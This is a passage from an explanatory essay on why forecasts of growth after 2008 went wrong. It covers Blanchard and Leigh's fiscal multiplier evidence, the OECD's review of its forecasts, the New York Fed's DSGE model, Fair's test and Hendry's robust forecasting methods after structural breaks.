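So β is −(m − k), and a β of −1.1 means the true multiplier was 1.1 higher than the assumed one. Suppose a country would have grown by 4% without cuts and plans cuts of 3% of GDP. With an assumed multiplier of 0.5, the forecast is for 2.5% growth. If the true multiplier is 1.6, output shrinks by 0.8%, and the error is −3.3 percentage points.

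The weak point is k, because forecasters rarely state the multiplier implicit in their models, and it depends on which taxes and spending change. Blanchard and Leigh argue that it averaged about 0.5. Two IMF studies had found multipliers of that size in mostly pre-crisis data, and forecasts for 1997 to 2008 show no sign of a mistake about fiscal policy. They conclude only that actual multipliers early in the crisis were "substantially above 1".

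Górnicka, Kamps and colleagues (2018) measured k more directly in *Learning about fiscal multipliers during the European sovereign debt crisis*. When the European Commission recommends extra deficit cuts to a country that has broken the EU's deficit limit, it publishes one forecast without the cuts and another with them. According to VoxEU, the two forecasts differ only in the extra cuts and their effects. If the cuts amount to 1% of GDP and lower forecast output by 0.6%, the forecasters must have assumed a multiplier of 0.6. Blanchard and Leigh had no such pair of forecasts, so their figure for k is an informed guess.

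There were good reasons to expect a higher multiplier than usual in 2010. Central banks normally soften the effect of deficit cuts by lowering interest rates, but rates in many countries were already close to zero. Households that couldn't borrow had to cut their spending as soon as their incomes fell. A study of 27 economies in the 1930s, when interest rates were also very low, had found a multiplier of about 1.6, which matches the sum of 0.5 and 1.1.

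### How well the result holds up

With only 26 observations, a few unusual countries could produce the whole result. Blanchard and Leigh therefore repeated the test on different groups.

| Economies | Number | β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 26 | −1.10 | 0.26 |
| Europe without Germany and Greece | 24 | −0.78 | 0.35 |
| Europe without countries in IMF programmes | 21 | −0.81 | 0.28 |
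| All advanced economies | 36 | −0.54 | 0.41 |
| Advanced economies with a central bank rate of 1% or less | 23 | −0.99 | 0.27 |
| Emerging economies outside Europe | 14 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

Germany and Greece had the two largest changes in fiscal policy. Without them, the estimate is still statistically significant, but plausible values range from almost zero to about 1.5. Including the two countries makes the original estimate much more precise, but they probably don't account for all of the effect.

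The estimate for all advanced economies is not significant. Blanchard and Leigh blame this mainly on Singapore, where growth was far above forecast, and New Zealand, which had a major earthquake after the IMF made its forecast. When they gave less weight to outliers, the estimate returned to −0.96. The results for countries with interest rates near zero and for emerging economies both fit their explanation for high multipliers, but the emerging-economy sample of 14 countries is too small to rule out a fairly large effect.

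Countries that planned large cuts may also have had other problems that forecasters underestimated. Blanchard and Leigh added measures of such problems to the regression one at a time, including government debt, banking crises, household debt and trade imbalances from before the crisis. The coefficient stayed between −0.92 and −1.17. They also checked whether governments with large planned cuts had cut more than they planned. On average, governments did cut more than planned, but the excess was unrelated to the size of the plan, so it can't explain why growth fell short by more where the plans were bigger.

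For each extra point of planned cuts, unemployment ended up 0.6 points higher than forecast, private consumption growth 0.8 points lower and investment growth 2.7 points lower. Forecast errors for exports had no clear relation to planned cuts. This is roughly what one would expect if austerity had reduced domestic demand more than forecasters thought.

Brancaccio and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Inside the IMF "mea culpa"*, tested two of the main objections with forecasts made from 2010 to 2017 for 21 European countries. They used a different measure of fiscal policy, the European Commission's estimate of discretionary fiscal effort. The Commission had argued that the original result reflected investors' reaction to governments that were doing too little about severe debt problems. If so, the relation should be much stronger in high-debt countries. Brancaccio and De Cristofaro found coefficients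 of −0.64 where government debt exceeded 60% of GDP and −0.71 where it did not.

The other objection came from economists who believe that spending cuts do less harm than tax increases. Brancaccio and De Cristofaro estimate that forecasters set the multiplier too low by 1.7 for spending cuts and by 0.8 for tax increases. These are errors, so they don't by themselves show which multiplier was larger. But an IMF staff note of 2009 had assumed multipliers of 0.3 to 1.8 for spending and only 0.3 to 0.5 for taxes. If forecasters started from similar multipliers and underestimated the one for spending by more, spending cuts probably did more harm.

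### The OECD's explanation

The OECD's own forecasts for 2007 to 2012 repeatedly overestimated growth. *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis*, its 2014 review of them, finds little evidence that underestimating the effect of deficit cuts contributed much to the errors in the recovery. The OECD's economists thought that Blanchard and Leigh's contrary result depended on including Greece.

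They put more weight on the euro area's debt crisis. Investors were demanding much higher interest from some governments than from Germany's, a difference known as the bond spread. The OECD repeatedly assumed in its forecasts that the crisis would stabilise or ease. Growth was weaker than forecast in the European countries where spreads turned out higher than the OECD had assumed. High spreads can slow an economy because they tend to raise borrowing costs for its banks and firms too.

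The assumption resembles the CBO's belief in a rebound, since both forecasters expected conditions to return to normal and kept expecting it after being wrong. It also fits Dominguez and Shapiro's finding that the biggest cuts to the American outlook coincided with news from Europe.

The OECD also found larger errors in countries that traded more and in those where foreign banks had a bigger presence. This suggests its forecasters had underestimated how far the crisis would spread across borders. The largest errors were in countries whose banks had entered the recession with little capital, according to a summary by Britain's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Errors were also larger in countries that regulated jobs and markets tightly.

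The disagreement with the IMF is partly about what counts as a cause. Blanchard and Leigh prefer to use only facts that forecasters had in April 2010, when nobody knew how high spreads would go. Their reason is that weak growth can raise spreads as well as result from them. Suppose a government cuts its spending, output falls more than expected, and investors begin to doubt that the government can repay its debts. A regression that includes the rise in spreads will then attribute to the debt crisis some of the damage done by the cuts.

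When Blanchard and Leigh included a measure of the rise in default risk, β shrank to −0.84 but remained significant. Greater default risk also went with weaker growth, so both austerity and default risk seem to explain part of the weakness. If investors' fears had grown for reasons unrelated to austerity, and had grown most in the countries planning the largest cuts, the first regression would have overstated the effect of austerity.

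The IMF and the OECD may also have underestimated the multiplier by different amounts. Blanchard and Leigh repeated their test on several organisations' forecasts for the same 17 countries. The coefficient was −1.13 for the IMF, −0.90 for the European Commission and only −0.53 for the OECD. In December 2010 the OECD had published estimates that implied a multiplier of nearly 1 for a balanced mix of spending cuts and tax increases. If its forecasters used a figure like that, its errors would imply a true multiplier of about 1.5, close to the 1.6 implied by the IMF's errors. That would explain why the OECD found little evidence of a mistake, since its mistake would have been smaller than the IMF's.

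After the review, the OECD gave its overall view of the world economy more influence over its country forecasts and began to use indices of financial conditions. It also pointed out that errors of similar size had followed the oil price shock of the early 1970s.

### Later years

The relation weakened after 2011. The table gives estimates of β for European countries in each two-year period, and asterisks mark those significant at the 5% level. The middle column comes from a rerun of Blanchard and Leigh's test with growth figures published in October 2015.

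| Forecast period | Blanchard and Leigh | Rerun with 2015 data | Brancaccio and De Cristofaro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | −0.70* | −0.67* | |
| 2010–11 | −1.10* | −1.31* | −0.84* |
| 2011–12 | −0.47 | −0.48 | −0.70* |
| 2012–13 | −0.36* | −0.50 | −0.42* |
| 2013–14 | | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| 2014–15 | | 0.04 | −1.02 |
| 2015–16 | | | −1.27 |
| 2016–17 | | | −0.10 |
| 2017–18 | | | −0.48 |

Blanchard and Leigh's last two figures were provisional because they used the IMF's newer forecasts in place of results that didn't yet exist. Blanchard and Leigh suggest that forecasters may have learned from their mistake, or that multipliers fell as credit became easier to get. The coefficients can't show which explanation is right, because β goes to zero whether the assumed multiplier rises from 0.5 to 1.6 or the true multiplier falls from 1.6 to 0.5.

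Brancaccio and De Cristofaro doubt that forecasters learned much. Their estimate for all years together is −0.64, and when they control for other country characteristics, the estimate for 2014–15 also becomes significant. The separate estimates for the later years are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion; the one for 2015–16, for example, has a standard error of 1.3.

Ireland may be part of the problem. Irish GDP grew by 25% in 2015, largely because multinational companies had rearranged their affairs for tax reasons. No forecaster could have predicted that from Irish fiscal policy, but Ireland is in the sample in every year. Brancaccio and De Cristofaro showed that extreme cases don't drive their result for the whole period, but they didn't show this for 2014–15.

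In *Fiscal policy and growth forecasts in the EU*, Cronin and McQuinn (2020) found an error in the opposite direction in one-year forecasts for 26 EU countries from 2013 to 2018. They excluded Greece, Britain, and the 2015 figures for Ireland and Malta. In the governments' own forecasts, each extra point of planned deficit cuts was associated with 0.6 points more growth than forecast. The European Commission's forecasts gave almost the same figure. They conclude that forecasters had gone from underestimating the multiplier to overestimating it.

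That is possible if forecasters had raised their multipliers a lot after the crisis. If they had raised them to 1.6, the true multiplier would now be about 1. If they were still using 0.5, the true multiplier would be slightly below zero, meaning deficit cuts would have helped growth even in the short run, which is hard to believe.

Blanchard and Leigh compared countries with one another in the same two years, whereas Cronin and McQuinn gave each country its own constant, so they in effect compared a country's years of large planned cuts with its other years. They did not allow for years in which growth was unexpectedly strong across Europe. If many governments planned cuts in such a year, the cuts would appear to explain the strong growth even if it had another cause. Allowing for each country's growth in the previous year lowers the coefficient to 0.4 in the governments' forecasts and to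 0.3 in the Commission's, where it is no longer significant at the 5% level.

They also found that when a country's output was further below potential than usual, its growth tended to beat the forecast. European forecasters after 2013 thus seem to have expected too little catch-up, whereas the American forecasters of 2011 had expected too much.

### Errors common to every country

A regression of this kind can explain why some countries have larger errors than others, but not an error that all of them share. Suppose the IMF had also overestimated trend growth in every European country by one percentage point a year. After two years, every country's growth would be two points further below its forecast. The constant α would fall from about 0.8 to −1.2, but β would still be −1.1. The austerity result would therefore look just as strong, even though most of the average error would have a different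 cause.

On average, growth in the 26 countries over 2010 and 2011 was 0.2 percentage points higher than the IMF had forecast in April 2010, so Blanchard and Leigh were explaining large differences between countries rather than a general shortfall. The average country planned cuts of only 0.5% of GDP. Underestimating the multiplier by 1.1 would therefore have lowered its growth by about 0.6 points relative to forecast over the two years, and other factors must have raised it by about 0.8 points.

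A cause of low growth that countries share can have little effect on β, as the unplanned deficit cuts show. On average, governments reduced their deficits by about 0.9% of GDP more than planned. With a multiplier of 1.6, that would have lowered growth by about 1.5 points over the two years. But the extra cuts were unrelated to the original plans, so they had almost no effect on β.

The OECD's results have the same limitation. They show that growth fell further short of forecasts where spreads were higher than assumed, but the debt crisis probably also hurt countries whose own spreads stayed low, by reducing their exports and making their firms more cautious. Comparing countries can't measure whatever part of the loss they all shared equally, or detect a productivity slowdown that forecasters had missed in every rich country.

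For the United States, the size of the errors is also evidence against austerity as the main cause. Federal Reserve policymakers overestimated growth by 1.3 points a year on average from 2010 to 2016. If they had underestimated the multiplier by 1.1, an error that large would have required planned deficit cuts of about 1.2% of GDP every year, or more than 8% of GDP in total. The European estimates also suggest that the mistake about multipliers had shrunk by 2013. Weak government purchases still accounted for 0.31 points a year of the error in Fernald and colleagues' model, so fiscal policy probably contributed to the American shortfall, but less than other causes.

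## The New York Fed's structural model in real time

One set of forecasts mostly avoided overestimating American growth, an error that comparing countries doesn't explain. In early 2011, Federal Reserve policymakers projected growth rates above 4%, while a mathematical model used by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast about 2%, much closer to the outcome. The economists attribute the model's accuracy to how it treats borrowing by firms after a financial crisis. The forecasts were good, but the case for that explanation is weaker, partly because simple forecasts that ignored banks and borrowing did about as well.

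### What the model contains

The New York Fed's model is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives forecasts from the assumed behaviour of households, firms and policymakers. Households choose how much to work, spend and save. Firms hire, invest and set prices, which they can change only occasionally. The central bank follows a rule that raises interest rates when inflation or output is high.

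The model's economy would grow at a constant rate without random shocks, such as a drop in productivity or a sudden wish among households to save more. The economists use past data to estimate which shocks have occurred and how fast each kind fades, and then forecast by letting the current shocks fade at those rates. The model therefore forecasts a rebound if the data point to shocks that fade within a year, and slow growth if they point to shocks that last.

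According to *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Cai, Del Negro and colleagues, 2018), the New York Fed adopted a medium-sized version of the model in 2008. This version was estimated from GDP growth, inflation, hours worked, labour's share of income and the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. The bank's economists began forecasting with it in 2010 and, according to the paper, added a financial sector the same year. A 2014 post on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, titled *An Assessment of the FRBNY DSGE Model's Real-Time Forecasts, 2010-13*, dates the addition to 2011. On either date, the economists had seen the crisis but not the slow growth of the following years.

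### How weak firms pay more to borrow

The financial sector uses an idea called the financial accelerator, which Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist built into a model of the business cycle in 1999. A firm pays for its buildings and machines partly with its own money and partly with loans. The more it relies on loans, the more likely it is to default, so lenders charge it more:

spread = normal spread + ζ × leverage + financial shocks

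The spread is the extra return that capital must earn above the safe interest rate, and reflects what firms pay to borrow. Leverage is the value of a firm's capital divided by its own net worth, measured here as a percentage above normal. In the version that Cai and colleagues later tested, the sensitivity of the spread to leverage, ζ, is 0.052 per quarter, so each 1% of extra leverage adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to the spread.

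Suppose a firm owns $100 of capital and owes $50. If the value of the capital falls by 10%, the firm still owes $50, so its net worth drops from $50 to $40. Its leverage rises from 2 to 2.25, the spread increases by about 2.5 points, and the firm invests less. When many firms do this, the price of capital falls further, which lowers their net worth again. Firms can rebuild their net worth only gradually, out of profits, so investment stays low for years.

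To track financial conditions, the economists gave the model data on the gap between yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year government bonds. That gap rose from 1.6 percentage points in early 2007 to 5.6 at the end of 2008, according to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee June 21-22, 2011 Presentation Materials* (2011).

The value of ζ comes mostly from the economists' initial assumptions rather than the data. In this kind of estimation, they start with a range they consider plausible and let the data shift it. Their estimate moved from 0.050 to 0.052, and the range hardly narrowed. The data had much more influence on the estimate of how long financial shocks last.

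### Interest rates near zero

The model's interest rate rule stopped being useful once rates were close to zero and the Federal Reserve had said they would stay there. The economists therefore entered the interest rates that financial markets expected over the following quarters as data. To make the model fit them, they added a new kind of shock, which is news today that rates will later depart from the rule.

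The model allows for expected rates to be low either because the central bank has promised extra stimulus, which should raise growth, or because the economy is weaker than the other data suggest, which should lower the forecast. Sbordone, Del Negro and Giannoni reported in *System DSGE Project Forecasts* (June 2012) that near-zero rates until mid-2014 were 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points lower than the old rule would have implied. In their forecast, the lower rates raised the level of output, but this effect began to fade at the end of 2012, which reduced growth from then on.

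### The record from 2011 to 2016

Cai and colleagues evaluated the forecasts the bank actually made between March 2011 and March 2016. They matched each private forecast with the last model forecast made before it, so the private forecasters often had newer data. They matched each set of policymakers' projections with the model forecast for the same meeting. The table compares root mean squared errors for output growth.

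| Compared with | Horizon | Number of forecasts | New York model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Chip consensus | 1 to 6 quarters | 19 at each | About the same |
| Blue Chip consensus | 7 quarters | 15 | About the same |
| Blue Chip consensus | 8 quarters | 8 | About the same |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2 to 6 quarters | 15 at each | About the same |
| Policymakers' median | Current year | 20 | Slightly worse |
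| Policymakers' median | Next year | 20 | Better |
| Policymakers' median | Third year | 16 | Much better |
| Policymakers' median | Fourth year | 6 | Better |

The current year counts as the first, so a "three-year" forecast made in March 2011 is for 2013. For inflation, the model was less accurate than the policymakers over the first two years and slightly more accurate after that.

Even where the table has more forecasts, they provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each year's four rounds of projections cover the same calendar years. The 16 forecasts for the third year cover only 2013 to 2016, and the six for the fourth year cover only 2014 to 2016. A forecaster would have done well on nearly all of them just by predicting that there would be no rebound.

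The quarterly comparison with private forecasters stops at two years, but the bank's 2014 post looks at forecasts for whole calendar years. The professional forecasters' predictions for each year from 2011 to 2014 started too high and gradually came down to where the model's had been all along. The model seems to have done better for the more distant years, where forecasters have little current news and rely mostly on their view of the recovery.

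### Four models at one meeting

In June 2011, Federal Reserve economists briefed policymakers on the forecasts of four such models, one from the Board of Governors and three from regional Reserve Banks. The last column below is calculated from the outcomes Lansing and Pyle used.

| Growth over the year | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.8 |
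| Board of Governors | 2.8% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 0.9 |
| Chicago | 3.1% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 2.0 |
| Philadelphia | 3.3% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 2.4 |
| Median of the four | 2.9% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 1.3 |
| Outcome | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | |

Only the New York model had a fully developed financial sector, so the ranking supports the economists' explanation. But the Board's model did nearly as well without one. Its economists traced much of the recession to a rise in risk premiums, the extra return that investors demand for taking risks, and the effects of that rise faded slowly. Including a long-lasting financial shock seems to have mattered more for the forecasts than modeling in detail how firms borrow.

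The Chicago forecast for growth in 2012 soon moved in the same direction, falling from 3.4% to 2.1% between April and June of that year. Sbordone and colleagues attribute the weakness in later years to a shock to lending spreads with very persistent effects. The Philadelphia model still forecast growth of 5.3% for 2013.

The four forecasts for 2012 ranged from 2% to 5%, so one of them was likely to be close to the outcome, and the people who built it had the most reason to write about it afterwards. The New York forecast was also much less certain than its single figure suggests, because it gave roughly a two-thirds chance that growth in 2012 would be between −1.3% and 4.6%, a range that includes the policymakers' 4%.

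Policymakers had this forecast but didn't adopt it, and neither did the New York Fed, which produced it. In May 2011 the bank's staff forecast 3.7% for 2011 and 3.9% for 2012, both at least two points too high (New York Fed, 2011). This is understandable, since the model had been forecasting for barely a year and nobody yet knew which of the four models to trust.

### Taking the financial sector out

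To find out what had made the forecasts accurate, Cai and colleagues ran two versions of a closely related model on the data available at each date from April 2011 to April 2016. The first was Frank Smets and Raf Wouters's standard 2007 model, which has no financial sector. The second added the financial accelerator and data on spreads. Each version gave them 21 forecasts at each horizon up to six quarters, 16 at seven quarters and 9 at eight.

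The model's growth forecasts were about as accurate as the Blue Chip consensus when it included a financial sector, and considerably worse when it did not. In January 2012, the version without a financial sector predicted a fast recovery, much as the policymakers did, while the version with one predicted even slower growth than the Blue Chip panel.

The two versions imply different causes for the recession. In the version with a financial sector, almost all of it comes from financial shocks, mainly to the risk premium. About 95% of such a shock remains from one quarter to the next, so 54% is left after three years. The shock keeps growth below normal for almost three years, and output starts to make up its losses only after that. In the other version, 89% remains each quarter, which leaves 24% after three years, and growth rebounds within a few quarters. Much of the recession in that version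 also comes from other shocks that fade quickly.

Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) explains why the second kind of forecast kept failing. When the rebound didn't come, the estimation treated the shortfall as another shock that would soon fade, so the next forecast included an even larger rebound. The CBO's estimates of the output gap repeatedly led to much the same mistake.

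The version with a financial sector also used surveys of long-run inflation expectations, but these alone do not explain its better growth forecasts, because adding only the surveys to the standard model left its growth forecasts as poor as before. The effects of the other differences are harder to separate. The version with a financial sector added both the accelerator and the data on spreads, so either could be responsible. The standard model also overstated the effect of the promise of low interest rates. Its growth forecasts improved somewhat when the economists left out the expected rates, but were still clearly worse than those of the version with a financial sector. Re-estimating the model also changed parameters that have nothing to do with credit. On average, a firm resets its price about every 13 quarters in the version with a financial sector and about every 6 in the one without.

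### Right for the wrong reason

A model can correctly forecast slow growth for the wrong reason. Suppose one forecaster thinks trend growth is 2.5% and subtracts half a point for the effects of the crisis, while another thinks trend growth has fallen to 2% and makes no adjustment. Both forecast 2%, so a year or two of growth figures can't show which explanation is right.

Cai and colleagues report that, from 2011 to 2016, the average of past growth would have predicted output up to two years ahead about as accurately as the model with a financial sector. This suggests that the accelerator mainly corrected the standard model's tendency to forecast rebounds, a fault that a simple average doesn't have.

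However, even a serious bias can be hard to see in this comparison, because growth varies so much from quarter to quarter. If quarterly growth typically differs from its average by 0.5 points, a forecaster who is too optimistic by one point a year has a root mean squared error of 0.56 instead of 0.50. The same limitation applies to the finding that the model only matched the Blue Chip consensus. The comparison with policymakers, who forecast growth over whole years, reveals bias better but covers very few years.

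The economists reply that nobody can use the simple average to study policy or to understand what drives the economy. That is true, but the usefulness of such analysis depends on whether the model has the causes right. They do offer one piece of evidence in the model's favour that the simple average can't match. When they gave the model data from April 1982, it forecast a very fast recovery, which is broadly what happened, because it traced that recession largely to high interest rates and other shocks that fade quickly. However, they used parameters estimated from data up to the beginning of 2016, so the estimates already reflected both recoveries.

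The fast fall in unemployment counts against the financial explanation. The New York model used data on hours worked but did not forecast unemployment. The Board's model, which relied on a similar risk premium shock, did forecast it, and its June 2012 forecast of 7¾% for the end of 2014 was far too high. Expensive credit, like other explanations based on weak demand, fits badly with the fall, which is easier to reconcile with slower trend growth.

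The New York Fed's economists used no data on total factor productivity (TFP) in their model until they replaced the model at the end of 2014. The new version could in principle capture a long slowdown in productivity. In reruns for 2011 to 2016, its growth forecasts were slightly less accurate than those of the version without TFP data at short and medium horizons, and slightly more accurate at horizons of seven quarters or more. These small differences are only weak evidence that a slower trend mattered little, because the version without TFP data already forecast slow growth and left little to correct. A more useful test would be to add TFP data to the model without a financial sector and see whether the false rebound disappears, but none of the versions they compared does this.

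*Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022) tested how well a DSGE model performs when its data series are swapped, as if inflation figures were entered as hours worked. The swaps did little harm to the model's performance, and in a large fraction of cases they improved its predictions. If a model can forecast as well with its variables mixed up, accurate forecasts are weak evidence that its account of households and firms is correct.

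The New York Fed model's success is good evidence that forecasters in 2011 should not have counted on a rebound, but much weaker evidence that credit was the reason the recovery was slow.

### Fair's test

Ray Fair, a Yale economist and a long-standing critic of DSGE models, asked whether their forecasts contain anything that past data alone do not. Such models rely heavily on past values of their variables, which might be doing all the work. Fair (2018), in *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts*, compared them with a rival that divides GDP into ten components and predicts each from its own last four values. For each horizon he estimated:

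actual growth = α + β × DSGE forecast + γ × rival forecast + error

If β is clearly different from zero and γ is not, the DSGE forecast contains useful information that the rival forecast lacks, and the rival adds nothing. Unlike a comparison of root mean squared errors, this method can detect useful information in forecasts that are always a point too high but get the ups and downs right.

Fair used four sets of DSGE forecasts. The table gives the results for the set from the New York economists. That set consists of reruns from 1992 to 2016 of the model version with a financial sector, not the forecasts the bank issued at the time.

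| Quarters ahead | β (t-statistic) | γ | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 (6.8) | 0.38 | 59% |
| 4 | 1.08 (4.5) | −0.04 | 43% |
| 8 | 0.90 (3.0) | −0.30 | 25% |
| 12 | 0.94 (1.9) | 0.03 | 20% |

None of the estimates of γ has a t-statistic above about 2, the usual standard for significance. So the DSGE forecasts of GDP did contain extra information, though the evidence is borderline at three years ahead. The DSGE forecasts of inflation added no information beyond past inflation. Fair was puzzled that such tight theoretical assumptions improved the forecasts of output.

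This is compatible with how well the simple average performed. Fair's data include the recession, when a model with information on credit had large changes in growth to predict. Growth was fairly steady during the recovery, so it was hard to do better than an average.

The results for the components of GDP fit the financial accelerator less well. The accelerator works through firms' investment, yet at two and four quarters the model's investment forecasts added nothing to forecasts based on past values. At eight quarters neither the model's forecasts nor those based on past values explained anything, and the model's had some value only at twelve. Its consumption forecasts were much better at long horizons. This doesn't contradict the theory outright, because the model's risk premium shock also makes households put off spending. But it suggests that any accuracy in the model's output forecasts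 had more to do with household spending than with the cost of credit to firms.

Fair's main worry is that the economists may have chosen some fixed parameters, or the form of the model itself, knowing about the crisis. That concern applies to his own test and to the reruns with and without a financial sector, but not to the forecasts made from 2011 onwards. Fair also asks whether entering private forecasters' interest rate expectations is a kind of cheating. Those expectations appear not to matter for forecasts of growth in the recovery. When Cai and colleagues left them out, the version with a financial sector was about as accurate as before. Leaving out the outside estimate of growth in the current quarter also made little difference from the second quarter onwards.

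### The model after 2016

Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The New York Fed DSGE Model*, found that the model forecast output growth as well as private forecasters did until the pandemic. From late 2020 to mid-2023, both made much larger errors, and the model's were worse than the private forecasters' at long horizons.

At the end of 2021 the model was again more pessimistic, forecasting weaker growth for 2022 than either professional forecasters or policymakers expected, and its forecast was more accurate. In June 2022, with the Federal Reserve raising interest rates, it forecast a fall in economic activity that did not happen. Del Negro and colleagues attributed this error partly to productivity but mostly to credit, because lending spreads stayed lower than the model had predicted after such a rise in interest rates.

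## Forecasting after a break, with a test on UK productivity

The New York Fed's model kept forecasting a rebound when it lacked a financial sector, and so did the CBO, using a quite different method. Michael Clements and David Hendry, econometricians at British universities, had described this kind of failure years before the recession. They explained it by location shifts, which are lasting changes in the mean or trend around which a series moves, rather than by anything specific to banks or budgets. A model that always returns to its mean will keep forecasting a return to the old mean after the mean has moved. Hendry and others have since tested a remedy against official forecasts of British productivity, which were too high for years.

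### Why shifts in the mean do the most harm

Every forecasting model leaves things out, uses imperfect data and relies on rough estimates. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, argue that these faults seldom cause "forecast failure", meaning forecasts much less accurate than the model's past fit would suggest. A model that omits something important fits the past badly, and its forecasts are about as inaccurate as that fit. Its errors average zero if the omitted influence averaged zero in the past and still does, but if the influence's mean shifts, the errors tend to be all too high or all too low.

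They illustrate this with two artificial series, each of which depends on the previous values of both. In one experiment they changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by 30 to 100 times the typical size of a random shock, but kept the means the same. The new data looked almost identical to the old. In another they changed only the means, by three times the size of a typical shock, and the break was easy to see.

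If they are right, forecasters after 2009 had little to gain from better estimation methods or more explanatory variables, unless one of those variables captured the shift.

### Deriving the average error

The simplest model that returns to its mean is an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past:

y(t) = m + r × (y(t−1) − m) + e(t)

Here m is the mean, e(t) is a random shock, and r, the feedback, is the share of any deviation from the mean that survives one period. From period T, the forecast for h periods ahead is:

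forecast = m + r^h × (y(T) − m)

Now suppose that the mean shifts by d and nobody updates the model. Once the series has settled around its new mean, y(T) is m + d on average, so the average forecast is m + r^h × d. The average outcome is m + d. The average error, outcome minus forecast, is therefore:

average error = d × (1 − r^h)

With r = 0.8 and d = −5, this is −1.0 at one period ahead, about −3.0 at four and −4.9 at twenty, nearly the whole shift. If the old mean was 100 and the new one is 95, the model forecasts 96 for the next period and about 98 for four periods ahead, but the series stays near 95. The model repeats these forecasts each period, so a chart shows a row of short lines slanting upwards from a flat one.

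As long as the model keeps its old mean and feedback, its average error is the same years after the shift as it is just after it.

The same algebra applies to growth rates, and the errors in forecast growth add up in the forecast level. Suppose productivity growth has averaged 2% a year and drops to 0.5%, and r is 0.5 a year. The model then overestimates growth by 0.75 percentage points in the first year and almost 1.5 points in the fifth. By then its forecast of the level of productivity is about 6% too high.

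The pattern of errors can help to show what has shifted. After a fall in the level alone, growth forecasts are worst for the near future, because the model forecasts that most of the catching up will happen early. In the example with a mean of 95, it forecasts a rise of 1.0 in the first period but only 0.5 in the fourth. After a fall in the growth rate, the errors get bigger the further ahead the forecast is.

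### What it costs to forecast no change

The obvious remedy is to forecast that the series will stay at its latest value. Once the series has settled, this forecast has no bias at any horizon. But the latest value includes recent random shocks, and the forecast treats them as permanent.

Let s be the series' normal standard deviation around its mean. The mean squared errors of the two forecasts are:

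old model: d² × (1 − r^h)² + s² × (1 − r^(2h))

no change: 2 × s² × (1 − r^h)

In the old model's formula, the first term is the squared bias and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even with the right mean. Since 1 − r^(2h) equals (1 − r^h) × (1 + r^h), both formulas can be divided by 1 − r^h. No change is then more accurate if:

2 × s² < d² × (1 − r^h) + s² × (1 + r^h)

This simplifies to s² < d². Forecasting no change is more accurate only if the shift is larger than the series' normal standard deviation, and in this example that condition is the same at every horizon. The table gives root mean squared errors for r = 0.8, d = −5 and s = 3.

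| Periods ahead | Old model after the shift | No change | Old model if nothing has shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The figures for the no-change forecast are the same whether or not the mean has shifted. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, describe methods of this kind as insurance. If the mean has not shifted, this insurance makes the error 5% larger one period ahead and 41% larger twenty periods ahead.

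The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the remedy, because it assumes that the series has already settled. One period after the shift, the series is still falling, so a no-change forecast for four periods ahead is too high by 2.4 on average, compared with 3.0 for the old model. Eight periods after the shift, the average bias of the no-change forecast has shrunk to 0.5.

By the rule above, forecasting American growth after 2009 by repeating the previous year's figure would have been less accurate than keeping the outdated trend. Growth probably varies around its trend by at least 1.6 percentage points, the Federal Reserve's typical one-year forecast error. That is twice the cut that policymakers eventually made to their estimate of longer-run growth.

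Other evidence suggests that many breaks are too small to be worth allowing for in forecasts. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) develops a test for whether allowing for a break would improve forecasts, not just whether a break exists. It applies the test to many macroeconomic series and finds that breaks that matter for forecasting are much rarer than the usual tests indicate.

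### Hendry's robust forecasts

A forecaster can keep most of a model and still remove the old means from it. Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, starts from the type of model that most official forecasters use, in which variables return to a normal relationship with one another:

growth = normal growth + pull × (latest gap − normal gap)

The gap might be the difference between the money people hold and the amount they usually hold at their level of income. Hendry replaces normal growth with the latest growth rate, and the normal gap with the gap one period earlier. Both replacements come from recent data, so they soon reflect a shift. Hendry does not change the pull, which he estimates from the whole history.

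This amounts to adding the model's last error to its next forecast. In the earlier example, the model forecast 96 and the outcome was 95, so the error was −1. The model's next forecast is again 96, and adding −1 gives 95, which is right on average. Forecasters have long made such corrections by hand, but Castle and colleagues point out that many past failures happened despite the corrections.

Hendry tested the method on British money holdings. In 1984 a change in the law allowed banks to pay interest on cheque accounts, and the amount of money in them rose faster than ever before. A model that had worked for almost a decade did not include the new interest payments and forecast a large fall. The table compares 20 one-quarter-ahead forecasts of growth in real money holdings, from late 1984 to mid-1989.

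| Method | Average error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Old model, robust version | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Model that includes the new interest payments | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| The same model, robust version | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Latest growth rate repeated | close to 0 | 2.3 |
| Average growth over the last four quarters | −0.07 | 1.8 |

The robust version removed most of the forecast error caused by the break, but a forecaster who understood the new law could have done considerably better. The robust version was also no more accurate than an average of the last four quarters, even though Hendry gave the models the actual interest rates and inflation for the quarter they were forecasting. The economic relationships in the model therefore seem to have added little once the means were removed.

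### Averaging over recent years

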